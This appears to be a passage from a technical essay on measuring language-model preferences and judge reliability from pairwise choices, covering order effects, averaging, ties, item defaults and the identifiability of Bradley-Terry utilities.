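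Reading the logits, where possible, is a better remedy because the analyst doesn't have to wait for rare answers. In the example, an analyst with both orders would read log-odds of 11 and −9, or 9 and −11, and recover the utility difference immediately.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, report that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens at each position for its low-cost model GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. When GPT-6 Luna judged which of two European political parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. At these extremes, a small error in probability causes a much larger error in the log-odds. For example, going from 99% to 99.5% raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 5.3.

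### Averaging the two orders

Many studies present both orders but then average the two choice probabilities or pool the answers, instead of solving the two equations. Averaging and pooling give the same result if each order has the same number of answers. Mazeika and colleagues pooled the answers for *Utility Engineering*.

Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of the first slot. If the utilities are equal, the average is 50%, however strong the order effect is. But averaging makes real preferences look weaker. In the opening example, the average of 95.3% and 26.9% is 61.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45. The true utility difference is 1, so without an order effect the model would pick i 73.1% of the time.

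Probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%. When i comes first, the order effect has already pushed the choice close to certainty, so the model's preference for i can add very little to the probability. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem because log-odds have no upper limit.

The table shows the effect for several utility differences, always with an order effect of 2.

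| True utility difference | i first | i second | Average | Log-odds of the average | Share of the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.21 | 43% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 1.05 | 53% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 2.74 | 68% |

The averaged probability, 61.1%, is still correct for predicting how often the model will pick i when the order is random. The model would pick i 73.1% of the time if it had no order effect, but nobody observes that rate directly.

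Liu and colleagues derive a simple formula for the shrinkage when options are nearly equal. Let D be the probability of picking the first of two equally good options minus the probability of picking the second. An order effect of 2 gives probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%, so D is 0.76. If σ(x) is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of x, and d is the utility difference, the averaged probability is

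m(d) = ½ [ σ(d + b) + σ(d − b) ]

The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ). At d = 0, the two terms have the same slope, so the slope of m is σ(b) × (1 − σ(b)). Since σ(b) = (1 + D)/2, this equals

(1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = (1 − D²)/4

At a probability of 50%, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by four times as much. The log-odds of the average therefore rise by 1 − D² for each unit of utility difference, compared with 1 if there were no order effect. With D = 0.76, the rise is 0.42. For a model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the rise is 0.36.

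This factor is exact only for the slope at a utility difference of zero, when both orders are equally common. It is a good approximation when most options are closely matched. The shrinkage is less severe at larger utility differences (see the table), but Liu and colleagues prove that if there is any order effect, a fit to the averaged probabilities always understates how strongly choices respond to utility.

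A fit that ignores order can underestimate the response to quality even more when the two orders are not equally common. In one calculation, b is 1 and the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons. The fit then recovers 53% of the true response to quality, whereas the formula for balanced orders would give 79%.

### Testing the formula on real judgments

Liu and colleagues studied what they call a judge's sensitivity, the number that multiplies the difference in quality between two answers to give the log-odds of preferring one. Researchers use sensitivity to decide which models to trust as judges. If they ignore the order in which the answers appear, a model that can tell good answers from bad may look unreliable because it also favours one slot.

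The test used 990 questions, each with answers from a different pair of the 45 candidate models. The team used 594 questions to estimate every judge's order effect and every candidate's score. On another 198, they held the scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without the order effect. The ratio of the two estimates should be close to 1 − D².

It was. Across 15 judges, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones. The largest corrections were for these two judges:

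| Judge | D | Sensitivity, ignoring order | Sensitivity, with order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Llama-4-Scout favoured the second slot. The formula treats both directions alike because it squares D.

The close match shows that the approximation is accurate for real comparisons, but not that the corrected sensitivities are true. When the orders are balanced and the quality differences are small, adding a fixed order effect to the fit changes the estimated sensitivity by this factor as a matter of algebra, whatever produced the answers. The test also left out three judges for which the ratio was zero or undefined, and these had the strongest preferences for the first slot.

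Better evidence for the order effect comes from predicting new answers. On four datasets, including an order effect for each judge reduced the log loss on held-out questions by 14% to 23%. Log loss penalises a fit for giving a low probability to the actual answer.

Averaging real judgments over both orders reduced sensitivity slightly for most models and a lot for a few. After averaging, the median model's sensitivity was 93% of the value from a fit that included an order effect. The figure was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout.

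The correction also changed a ranking of six chatbots based on their answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts. Without an order effect in the analysis, the combined verdicts of 20 judges put claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. With the effect included, those two swapped places, and all six positions matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. One swap in a short list is modest support for the method, but it shows that ignoring order can change which option comes first.

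### What survives averaging

That reversal does not contradict Cai and colleagues' proof that averaging preserves the direction of each preference. For a single model and a pair that appears equally often in both orders, they show that the averaged probability of picking i is above 50% if b is constant and i has the higher utility. The MT-Bench ranking combined 20 judges, and the fit that put claude-v1 first did not average matched orders.

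Even with one model and balanced orders, the guarantee covers only pairs that the model compared directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 1.9, b is 2, and the researcher compares only A with B, B with C, and D with C. After averaging, the gaps between A and B and between B and C each appear as 0.45, which puts A 0.90 above C. The gap between D and C appears as 0.98, so the fitted utilities rank D above A, although A has the higher true utility. Mazeika and colleagues compared only some of their 124,750 possible pairs, so many of their fitted rankings depend on chains like these.

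The example also shows that averaged choices no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that model, the two steps of 0.45 in log-odds should add up to 0.90, but a direct comparison of A and C would give 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that with a nonzero order effect and at least one triangle of comparisons, no set of utilities reproduces all the averaged probabilities, except by coincidence. The misfit can be hard to notice because log-odds of 0.90 and 1.05 correspond to probabilities of 71% and 74%, and a fit that is off by three percentage points would still predict the more common choice correctly.

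Averaging over the two orders does not preserve the ratios of utility differences. In the earlier table, the true difference of 4 is four times the true difference of 1, but after averaging it is about six times as large. Averaging would preserve the ratios if it shrank every difference by the same factor. This is nearly true over a narrow range of small differences, as Cai and colleagues point out, but not when a study includes both trivial and enormous outcomes.

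The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* depend on such a ratio, the gap between two goods' curves divided by their shared slope. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the gap is 2, so the true rate is e⁴, or about 55. With an order effect of 2, a utility difference of 1 between two quantities of the same good appears as 0.45, which implies a slope of 0.225, and the gap of 2 appears as 1.05. The calculated exchange rate would then be e^(1.05/0.225), or about 106. A fit to many comparisons would mix large and small differences, so its error could be larger or smaller than this.

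The distortion can be greater if the order effect varies between comparisons. Suppose it is 2 when a model compares two quantities of one good and 1 when it compares different goods. Small differences then shrink to 42% of their true size in the first case and 79% in the second. A true exchange rate of 10 would appear to be about 75. Solving the two equations for each pair would give 10 in both cases, provided the order effect within each pair changes only in sign when the options trade places.

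## Is a model that flips with the order indifferent?

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever one was option A. A model flips on a pair if it picks a different option when the order is reversed. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, so a pair that always flips counts as an even split.

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that the order of the options sometimes affected the model's answer more than their content did. They argued that the model was following a simple heuristic that outweighed any preference it had. *Utility Engineering* responded with an appendix arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking "A" or always picking "B".

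### The case for indifference

The appendix varies the amount of money in the car example. In both orders, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. It flipped only at an amount in between, where the two options might well be about equally attractive. When pairs had no clear winner, each model also tended to favour one letter, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as if it had a standard answer for close calls. Larger models flipped less often.

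The team also tested the idea on many models by fitting utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging made the fit much better at predicting held-out choices, which they call strong evidence that flips represent indifference. However, averaging removes the advantage of the favoured slot, so it should improve the fit even if that advantage was outweighing real preferences.

The car example also fits both readings. Suppose that GPT-4o's utility for money is 4 × ln(amount) and that the first slot adds 2 to the log-odds. The model is then more likely to choose whichever option is listed first whenever the two utilities differ by less than 2. If the car is worth $2,000 to the model, its choice flips with the order for amounts between about $1,200 and $3,300. If the car is worth $4,500, its choice flips between about $2,700 and $7,400. Both cases match GPT-4o's usual answer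 at all three amounts, but the model prefers the $3,000 in the first case and the car in the second, with a utility difference of 1.6 each time.

### How far a flip limits the utility difference

The table gives results for an order effect of 3 towards the first slot. The flip rate is the chance that a model asked once in each order picks the first slot both times.

| Utility difference | First slot chosen, better option first | First slot chosen, better option second | Flip rate | Better option's share without an order effect |
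|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 86% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 73% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 26.9% | 27% | 98.2% |

An indifferent model usually flips with the order, and so does a model with a utility difference of 1. With ten answers in each order, the better option would win about 11 of the 20 if the utility difference is 1, and each option would win about 10 if the model is indifferent. Sampling noise moves these counts by about one, so 20 answers would rarely distinguish the two models.

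If a model's choice consistently flips with the order, the utility difference is probably smaller than the order effect. If the order effect is 0.5, the model is close to indifferent. If it is 3, the model could prefer one option strongly enough to choose it more than 90% of the time without the order effect.

An analyst can remove an order effect by comparing the answers from both orders, but can't remove the ordinary noise in a single answer this way. One defence of the original procedure is that Thurstone's model already allows for noise and order is just another source of it. This is still reasonable for predicting choices when the order is random.

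A constant order effect and a tie-breaking rule can also produce the same flips. One model might always add 3 to the log-odds of the first option, while another ignores order unless the utility difference is below 3, in which case it picks the first option. If both always give their most likely answer, they make the same choices. Telling them apart requires their choice probabilities on pairs with a clear winner. With a utility difference of 5, the first model picks the better option 99.97% of the time when it comes first and 88.1% when it comes second. The second model picks it 99.3% of the time in either order.

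### Preferences behind the flips

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for preferences in pairs where a model's choice flips with the order. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two CVs for a job, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. Each task had four tiers of quality, and the two options always came from the same tier. The team later repeated the colour task with Claude 4 Sonnet.

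The favoured slot changed with the quality of the options. The table gives the share of choices for the first-listed colour at temperature 1.

| Model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

The CVs produced a similar shift. In the best tier, the three models picked the first CV 63% to 100% of the time. In the weakest tier, they picked the second almost every time.

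If the model used one letter to mean "no preference", it should favour the same slot in every quality tier, because the options within each tier were closely matched. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare options with a baseline from its training data, overvaluing those above it and undervaluing those below. If the first slot strengthens this distortion, coming first would help good options and hurt poor ones. Whatever the cause, a single order effect can't describe all four tiers.

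The team classifies each pair by how often an option wins over both orders, first at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its likeliest answer, and then at temperature 1:

- A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if the model flips at temperature 0 but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
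- The model is indifferent if it flips at temperature 0 and splits evenly at temperature 1.

If the order effect is the same size whichever option it favors, a preference is robust when the utility difference between the options exceeds that effect, and fragile when the difference is smaller but not zero.

At temperature 0, every model flipped on the colours in every tier, picking the same slot at least 98% of the time. The team then collected 600 answers for each pair at temperature 1, half in each order. Eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 CV pairs had a statistically significant winner. If the models were indifferent throughout, about one of the 24 pairs would be significant by chance. So at temperature 0, models often chose an option because of its slot, even though they chose it less often than the alternative at temperature 1. Such an option is worse by the model's own choices,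 but not necessarily by anyone else's standard.

Most of these preferences were small, but some were not. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, despite picking the second slot in 80% of comparisons. Solving the two equations for this pair gives a utility difference of about 1.0 and an order effect of about 1.7 towards the second slot. Both estimates are approximate because the 80% figure comes from only 100 of the 600 answers. Without the order effect, the model would choose Pale Linen about 74% of the time.

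The study shows that a model can flip with the order without being indifferent, even when the options are closely matched. It doesn't establish how common fragile preferences are, because the team deliberately chose pairs in which neither option won consistently.

Yin and colleagues recommend repeating questions at a higher temperature to recover hidden preferences. The method works because it compares both orders. The higher temperature only makes the less likely answers common enough to count, so an analyst who can read the logits doesn't need it.

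They also propose measuring the strength of a preference by the winning share. This is unreliable when order effects differ between pairs. A utility difference of 2 with an order effect of 3 gives the better option 63% of the pooled choices, while a difference of 1 with no order effect gives it 73%.

### Adding a tie to the choice model

A more direct approach is to let the language model answer that the options are equal. Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties in 1970. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines his version with an order effect to analyse how people and eight language models compare chatbot answers that differ only in where an advertisement appears.

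Let x be the utility of the first option, minus the utility of the second, plus the order effect. The probabilities of the three answers are then in the ratio

first : second : tie = e^(x/2) : e^(−x/2) : ν

where ν (nu) sets how readily the model declares a tie. The log-odds of the first option over the second are still x, so both orders together give the utility difference and the order effect as before. The remaining quantity is

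ν = P(tie) / √( P(first) × P(second) )

A tie is most likely when x is zero. With an order effect, x is zero when that effect exactly cancels the utility difference, not when the options have equal utility. The table uses ν = 2.

| Utility difference | Ties, no order effect | Ties, order effect 3, better option first | Ties, order effect 3, better option second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
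| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 47% | 21% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 39% | 14% | 47% | 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 9% | 50% | 30% |

When there is no order effect, ties become less common as the utility difference grows. But a strong order effect keeps the average tie rate nearly constant, so the rate is almost useless as a measure of indifference.

Tie rates also vary widely between models. When Ai and colleagues asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the answer, without labelling the advertisement as sponsored, GPT-5.4 chose a tie 3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%. Both models received the same pairs and instructions, which told them to choose a tie when uncertain. ν acts like a default towards a tie. If Davidson's model is right, the data determine the size of ν, but we can't tell from them whether a high value comes from real indifference or from a habit of avoiding a verdict.

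All eight models declared ties less than 5% of the time when asked which version they preferred overall, but 13% to 45% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the two versions swapped positions. Some of this inconsistency may be sampling noise, but a forced choice can't explain it, because the models could declare a tie. The fitted order effect ranged from −0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which favoured the second slot, to 0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was close to zero for GPT-5.4, even though 13% to 23% of that model's verdicts were inconsistent. Order effects that favour different slots for different pairs can average out to near zero.

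### What happens to flips when "Equal" is available

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judgments with and without an Equal option. Four models judged 1,200 pairs of science news summaries, matched for length, in both orders. The original article came either before or after the summaries.

| Judge | Article position | Flips, forced choice | Flips, Equal allowed | Equal in one order only | Equal in both orders |
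|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
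| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the team added an Equal option, few flips turned into Equal in both orders, though most should have if flips were a substitute for "equal". Flips became rarer in seven of the eight settings, but many pairs now received Equal in one order and a winner in the other. With both kinds of inconsistency counted, order changed the answer more often in six settings than it had without the option.

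The Equal option also changed how models chose between the two summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered Equal, yet its flips rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first. GPT-4o-mini answered Equal in only 0.5% of its verdicts when the article came last, but its share of first-slot choices rose from 37% to 60%. In Davidson's model, a tie option that nobody uses has no effect on the other answers. Repeating an identical prompt changed less than 3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts between the summaries, while changing the wording changed 24%. The new instructions evidently altered the order effect itself.

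Equal answers give some information about how close the options are. Zarei and colleagues scored how similar the summaries were in content, with 1 meaning identical. Under forced choice, pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 and pairs with a consistent winner averaged 0.868, a negligible gap. When Equal was available, pairs that received it in both orders averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs that never received it. Summaries with similar content can still differ in quality, but we would expect this pattern if Equal tracked indifference better than flips do.

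The Equal option was most effective when a judge first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared them on four separate criteria. Flips fell to between 2% and 10%, and judges answered Equal in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons. But only 9% to 29% of comparisons had a consistent winner, compared with 37% to 73% under the same procedure without the Equal option. The option therefore replaced many consistent choices as well as flips. Those choices may have reflected very weak preferences, or the judges may have used Equal too readily.

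How often a model answers Equal can depend on its reasoning effort. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered Equal 12.7% of the time at low effort and 2.3% at high effort. More reasoning may have helped the model find real differences between the summaries, or it may have made the model more willing to pick a winner.

### Neutral answers and rankings of values

The answer format can change conclusions about a model's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this in response to the exchange rates reported in *Utility Engineering*. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries, while scales with a neutral midpoint gave very different results. They conclude that the answers largely reflect the format rather than stable preferences.

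In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's stated preferences by asking it to choose between two values in the abstract, and its revealed preferences by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

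When every question forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" as answers to the abstract questions raised it markedly, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Also allowing these answers in the dilemmas brought it near or below zero for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps to explain both changes. In the abstract questions, where 48% to 100% of answers were neutral, this may have removed weak preferences and left the stronger ones. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that few choices remained for ranking the values. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that the rankings were unreliable, not that the models' choices contradicted their stated values.

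This explanation assumes that the neutral options only filtered out weak preferences. They may also have changed the remaining choices, as the Equal option did for DeepSeek-V3.1. One could check whether the forced-choice answers give the same ranking when restricted to pairs where the model still chose one of the two options after neutral ones were added. "Depends" is also a poor measure of indifference, because a model that strongly favours honesty in one situation and privacy in another has good reason to give that answer.

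It is easier to test whether flips or ties indicate indifference when the researcher knows where a model should be indifferent. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) provides such cases by having a model answer on behalf of a fictional user whose description states, for example, that they prefer stable options but are indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model reports what the description states, makes a forced choice, or chooses from a menu that includes indifference. If the model flipped only where the user was indifferent, and chose the indifferent answer in the same cases, that would support Mazeika and colleagues' reading of flips, at least for preferences stated in a prompt.

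## Which defaults survive any change of order?

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between two outcomes:

- "A dying river runs clear again, and children swim in it."
- "A city plants 1,000 trees."

The model picks the river 95.3% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. Solving the equations for the two orders gives an order effect of 2 and a utility difference of 1 in favour of the river. But the river had the more vivid wording in both orders. If that wording adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the model's utility for the trees is 0.5 higher than for the river. Reversing the order can't remove this item default, because it moves with the option.

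### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues prove that no set of comparisons can separate an item default from the utilities if each option has its own utility and a fixed wording. Let x be 1 for a vividly worded option and 0 for a plain one, let c be the amount that vivid wording adds, and let b be the order effect. When option i comes first,

log-odds of i over j = (uᵢ − uⱼ) + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

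Now choose any number δ (delta). Add δ times x to every utility, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

(uᵢ + δxᵢ) − (uⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

The utilities contribute δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) more to the log-odds and the wording term contributes the same amount less, so the log-odds stay the same for every pair in both orders. The table applies this to the river and the trees, with the utility of the trees set to zero.

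| δ | Utility of the river | Pull of the vivid wording | Log-odds of the river, listed first | Log-odds of the river, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Comparing the river with other outcomes doesn't separate its utility from the pull of its wording. Against any plainly worded outcome, the two affect the choice only through their sum, which is 1 in every row. Against another vivid outcome, the pull cancels and both utilities rise by the same δ, so their difference doesn't change. The choices determine only the order effect and, up to the usual constant, each option's apparent utility, which is its utility plus its item default.

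Statisticians have long known this, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that utilities can absorb any feature that stays the same in every comparison, so the analyst needs further constraints. Features that vary between comparisons, such as home advantage or position in a list, don't have this problem. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a general condition. With one utility fixed at zero, the utilities and coefficients are identifiable if no column of the data matrix is a weighted sum of the others. A column for fixed wording always violates this condition, because it equals the sum of the columns for the vividly worded options.

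### Measuring the missing information

Xu and colleagues checked the result on real choices with a profile likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices under given parameter values. To profile it, the analyst fixes c, finds the utilities and order effect that fit the choices best, and records the logarithm of the likelihood. Repeating this for other values of c produces a curve, which peaks where c fits best and is flat if all values fit equally well. The curve's height is in nats, and a rise of 1 nat makes the choices about 2.7 times as probable.

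The test must refit the utilities for each value of c. An earlier version changed c but held the utilities fixed, and the likelihood fell sharply only because the utilities couldn't adjust to compensate.

In this experiment, four open-weight models judged 48 pools of short answers to a request for an overview of the Moon, with 240 comparisons in the smallest pools and 6,320 in the largest. Each answer contained six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. An elaborate version added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. When each version of an answer had its own utility, the profile was flat to 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools. This confirms the algebra, which guarantees a flat profile whatever the models choose.

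Xu and colleagues also tested fifteen judges on pools of 30 answers, each with exactly five fully correct answers. They counted how many of the correct answers the fitted ranking placed in its top five, with and without a correction for elaboration. The table shows the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Estimated pull of elaboration | Order effect | Top five found, no correction | Top five found, with correction |
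|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 1.08 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 1.32 | −1.30 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 93% | 87% |

Asking the first five judges in both orders and taking a majority vote didn't help. On average, they found about 61% of the best answers with or without the vote. The correction raised this to about 85%, though the gain was statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, which had ten pools each. Stronger judges generally showed little pull towards elaboration, but the evidence for some of them is limited. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, judged only one pool.

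The order effects in the table come from the choices alone, but the estimated pulls of elaboration also depend on the assumption that elaboration is unrelated to quality. That assumption was correct here because Xu and colleagues had made the two unrelated.

### How a prior produces an answer

That assumption enters through a prior, a probability distribution that states which parameter values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues used normal distributions centred on zero for both the utilities and c. Many splits between utility and default fit the choices equally well, and the software returns the one with the highest prior probability. Let φ (phi) be apparent utility, N the number of options, λ the strength of the prior on the utilities, and τ (tau) the standard deviation of the prior on c. The estimate is then

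c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

The covariance Cov(φ, x) is positive when vividly worded options tend to have higher apparent utilities. The formula treats this tendency as an effect of the wording and shrinks the estimate by an amount that depends on τ. It can't distinguish whether the tendency comes from the model favoring vivid wording or from the vividly worded outcomes really being better.

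Here is an example with four outcomes and λ = 1. The apparent utilities are the same throughout, and only τ changes.

| Outcome | Wording | Apparent utility | Utility if 1/τ² = 0.1 (c = 1.82) | Utility if 1/τ² = 10 (c = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | vivid | 2 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| Q | vivid | 1 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| R | plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | plain | −1 | −1 | −1 |

R ranks above Q under one prior and below it under the other, although both fits predict exactly the same choices. With a tight prior on c, the model's lack of bias is an assumption rather than a finding. Estimating τ from the data doesn't solve the problem, because every value of c still fits the choices equally well.

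A constraint can replace the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) requires the utilities to average zero and be uncorrelated with the measured features, and proves that this makes both the utilities and the coefficients identifiable. In the example, c would be 2, which gives vivid and plain outcomes the same average utility. This normalisation does no harm if the aim is to predict choices, but treating the results as a model's values assumes that vividly worded outcomes are worth no more on average than plain ones.

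That could easily be wrong in a study of values. People tend to describe catastrophes, such as the asteroid impact in *Utility Engineering*, more vividly than everyday gifts. A correction for vividness might therefore remove part of the utility it is supposed to reveal.

### When the correction helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues found on existing datasets that correcting for length and formatting can raise a model's agreement with human choices, but doesn't always. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. In some subsets, the worse answer was deliberately made to look more impressive. In one of these, Neighbor, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although people had marked it as better only 13% of the time. The correction raised agreement from 58% to 86%. In the Natural subset, where the model favoured longer answers about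 as often as people did, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

However, this correction used the human choices to estimate the effects of length and formatting. It shows that GPT-4o-mini's tendency to choose longer options was misleading on the deliberately deceptive pairs, but it doesn't show that anyone could have discovered this from GPT-4o-mini's choices alone.

On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher. Correcting for length without using those scores reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the share fell from 58% to 52%. Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may itself rank detailed answers higher, so SummEval is better evidence that the correction removed real quality.

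In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the feature increased, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mostly on the size of the bias and the number of options. An analyst can't directly check a new dataset against that threshold, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the true quality. The correction also did harm when the simulated judge was unbiased, lowering the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

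### Two wordings that share one utility

The design that Xu and colleagues call paired rendering shows the same content in two wordings. For the river, it works as follows:

1. Write a plain version, such as "A polluted river recovers."
2. Give both versions the same utility in the fit.
3. Ask the model to choose between the two versions, in both orders.
4. Use the result to correct the comparison with the trees.

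In step 3, the utilities cancel, leaving only the pull of the wording, c, and the order effect, b. If c is 1.5 and b is 2, the log-odds of picking the vivid version are 3.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 97.1% and 37.8%. The average of the two log-odds is c, or 1.5. Subtracting this from the river's apparent lead of 1 gives a utility difference of −0.5, so the model prefers the trees. If the vivid wording had no pull, the probabilities would be 88.1% and 11.9%.

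The proof of non-identifiability no longer works because it needs to add δ to the utility of the vivid version and nothing to that of the plain version. Both versions now have the same utility, so δ must be zero.

The table gives the height of the profile likelihood, from its lowest to its highest point within 1 of the best estimate of c.

| Contents, each in two wordings | Comparisons | Separate utilities (nats) | Shared utilities (nats) |
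|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

Even a difference of 10.8 nats makes the choices about 49,000 times as probable at the best value of c as at the worst value in the range. Once the two wordings share a utility, more data helps and the estimate no longer needs a prior. With 40 contents, a weak prior on the utilities moved the estimate of c by only 0.09 on average, although a strong one moved it by 0.66.

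Both columns come from the same choices and differ only in whether the analyst gives the two wordings one utility or two. The additional information about c therefore depends entirely on the assumption that both wordings describe the same outcome. If every outcome appears in both wordings, the analyst can test whether the effect of vivid wording varies between outcomes, but not whether a constant effect is a default or a real preference for the vivid version. Still, it is usually easier to judge whether two sentences describe the same outcome than whether vividness and value are unrelated across hundreds of outcomes.

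Some chatbot rankings use a looser version of this assumption. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives each chatbot one utility and adds a coefficient for the length of each response. Length varies between responses from the same chatbot, so its coefficient can be identifiable. But interpreting that coefficient as bias assumes that a chatbot's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones.

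Paired wording also measures only the difference between two wordings, so any pull from the word "river", which appears in both versions, remains part of the utility. This matters for exchange rates between lives in different countries, because every version of the outcome has to identify the country. When the option is a word, as with the first names that Blumer and colleagues used, there may be no second wording.

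### Testing a correction against known answers

A researcher who can't produce paired wordings can instead check the correction against trusted anchors, which are pairs whose correct answer is known from people or a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues fit the data with and without the correction and apply it only if the corrected fit agrees with the anchors at least as often as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule on five judges and 60 pools, drawing 100 random sets of anchors for each pool. A false activation is when the rule applies the correction even though the feature reflects real quality.

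| Anchors | Correction applied when it should be | False activations in 6,000 decisions | Upper 95% limit on the share of pools affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 6.0% |

The rule rarely does harm, but it misses many cases where the correction would help. When elaboration was misleading, the rule with 40 anchors found 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. No failures occurred in 60 pools, but with that sample size the upper limit on the failure rate is still 6%.

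Forty anchors cost about $0.14 at July 2026 prices, ten times the roughly $0.014 for a cheap model's comparisons in one pool. If the feature's relation to quality is the same across 100 similar pools, the same anchors can serve all of them and add about 10% to the cost of the comparisons.

### From judging answers to measuring values

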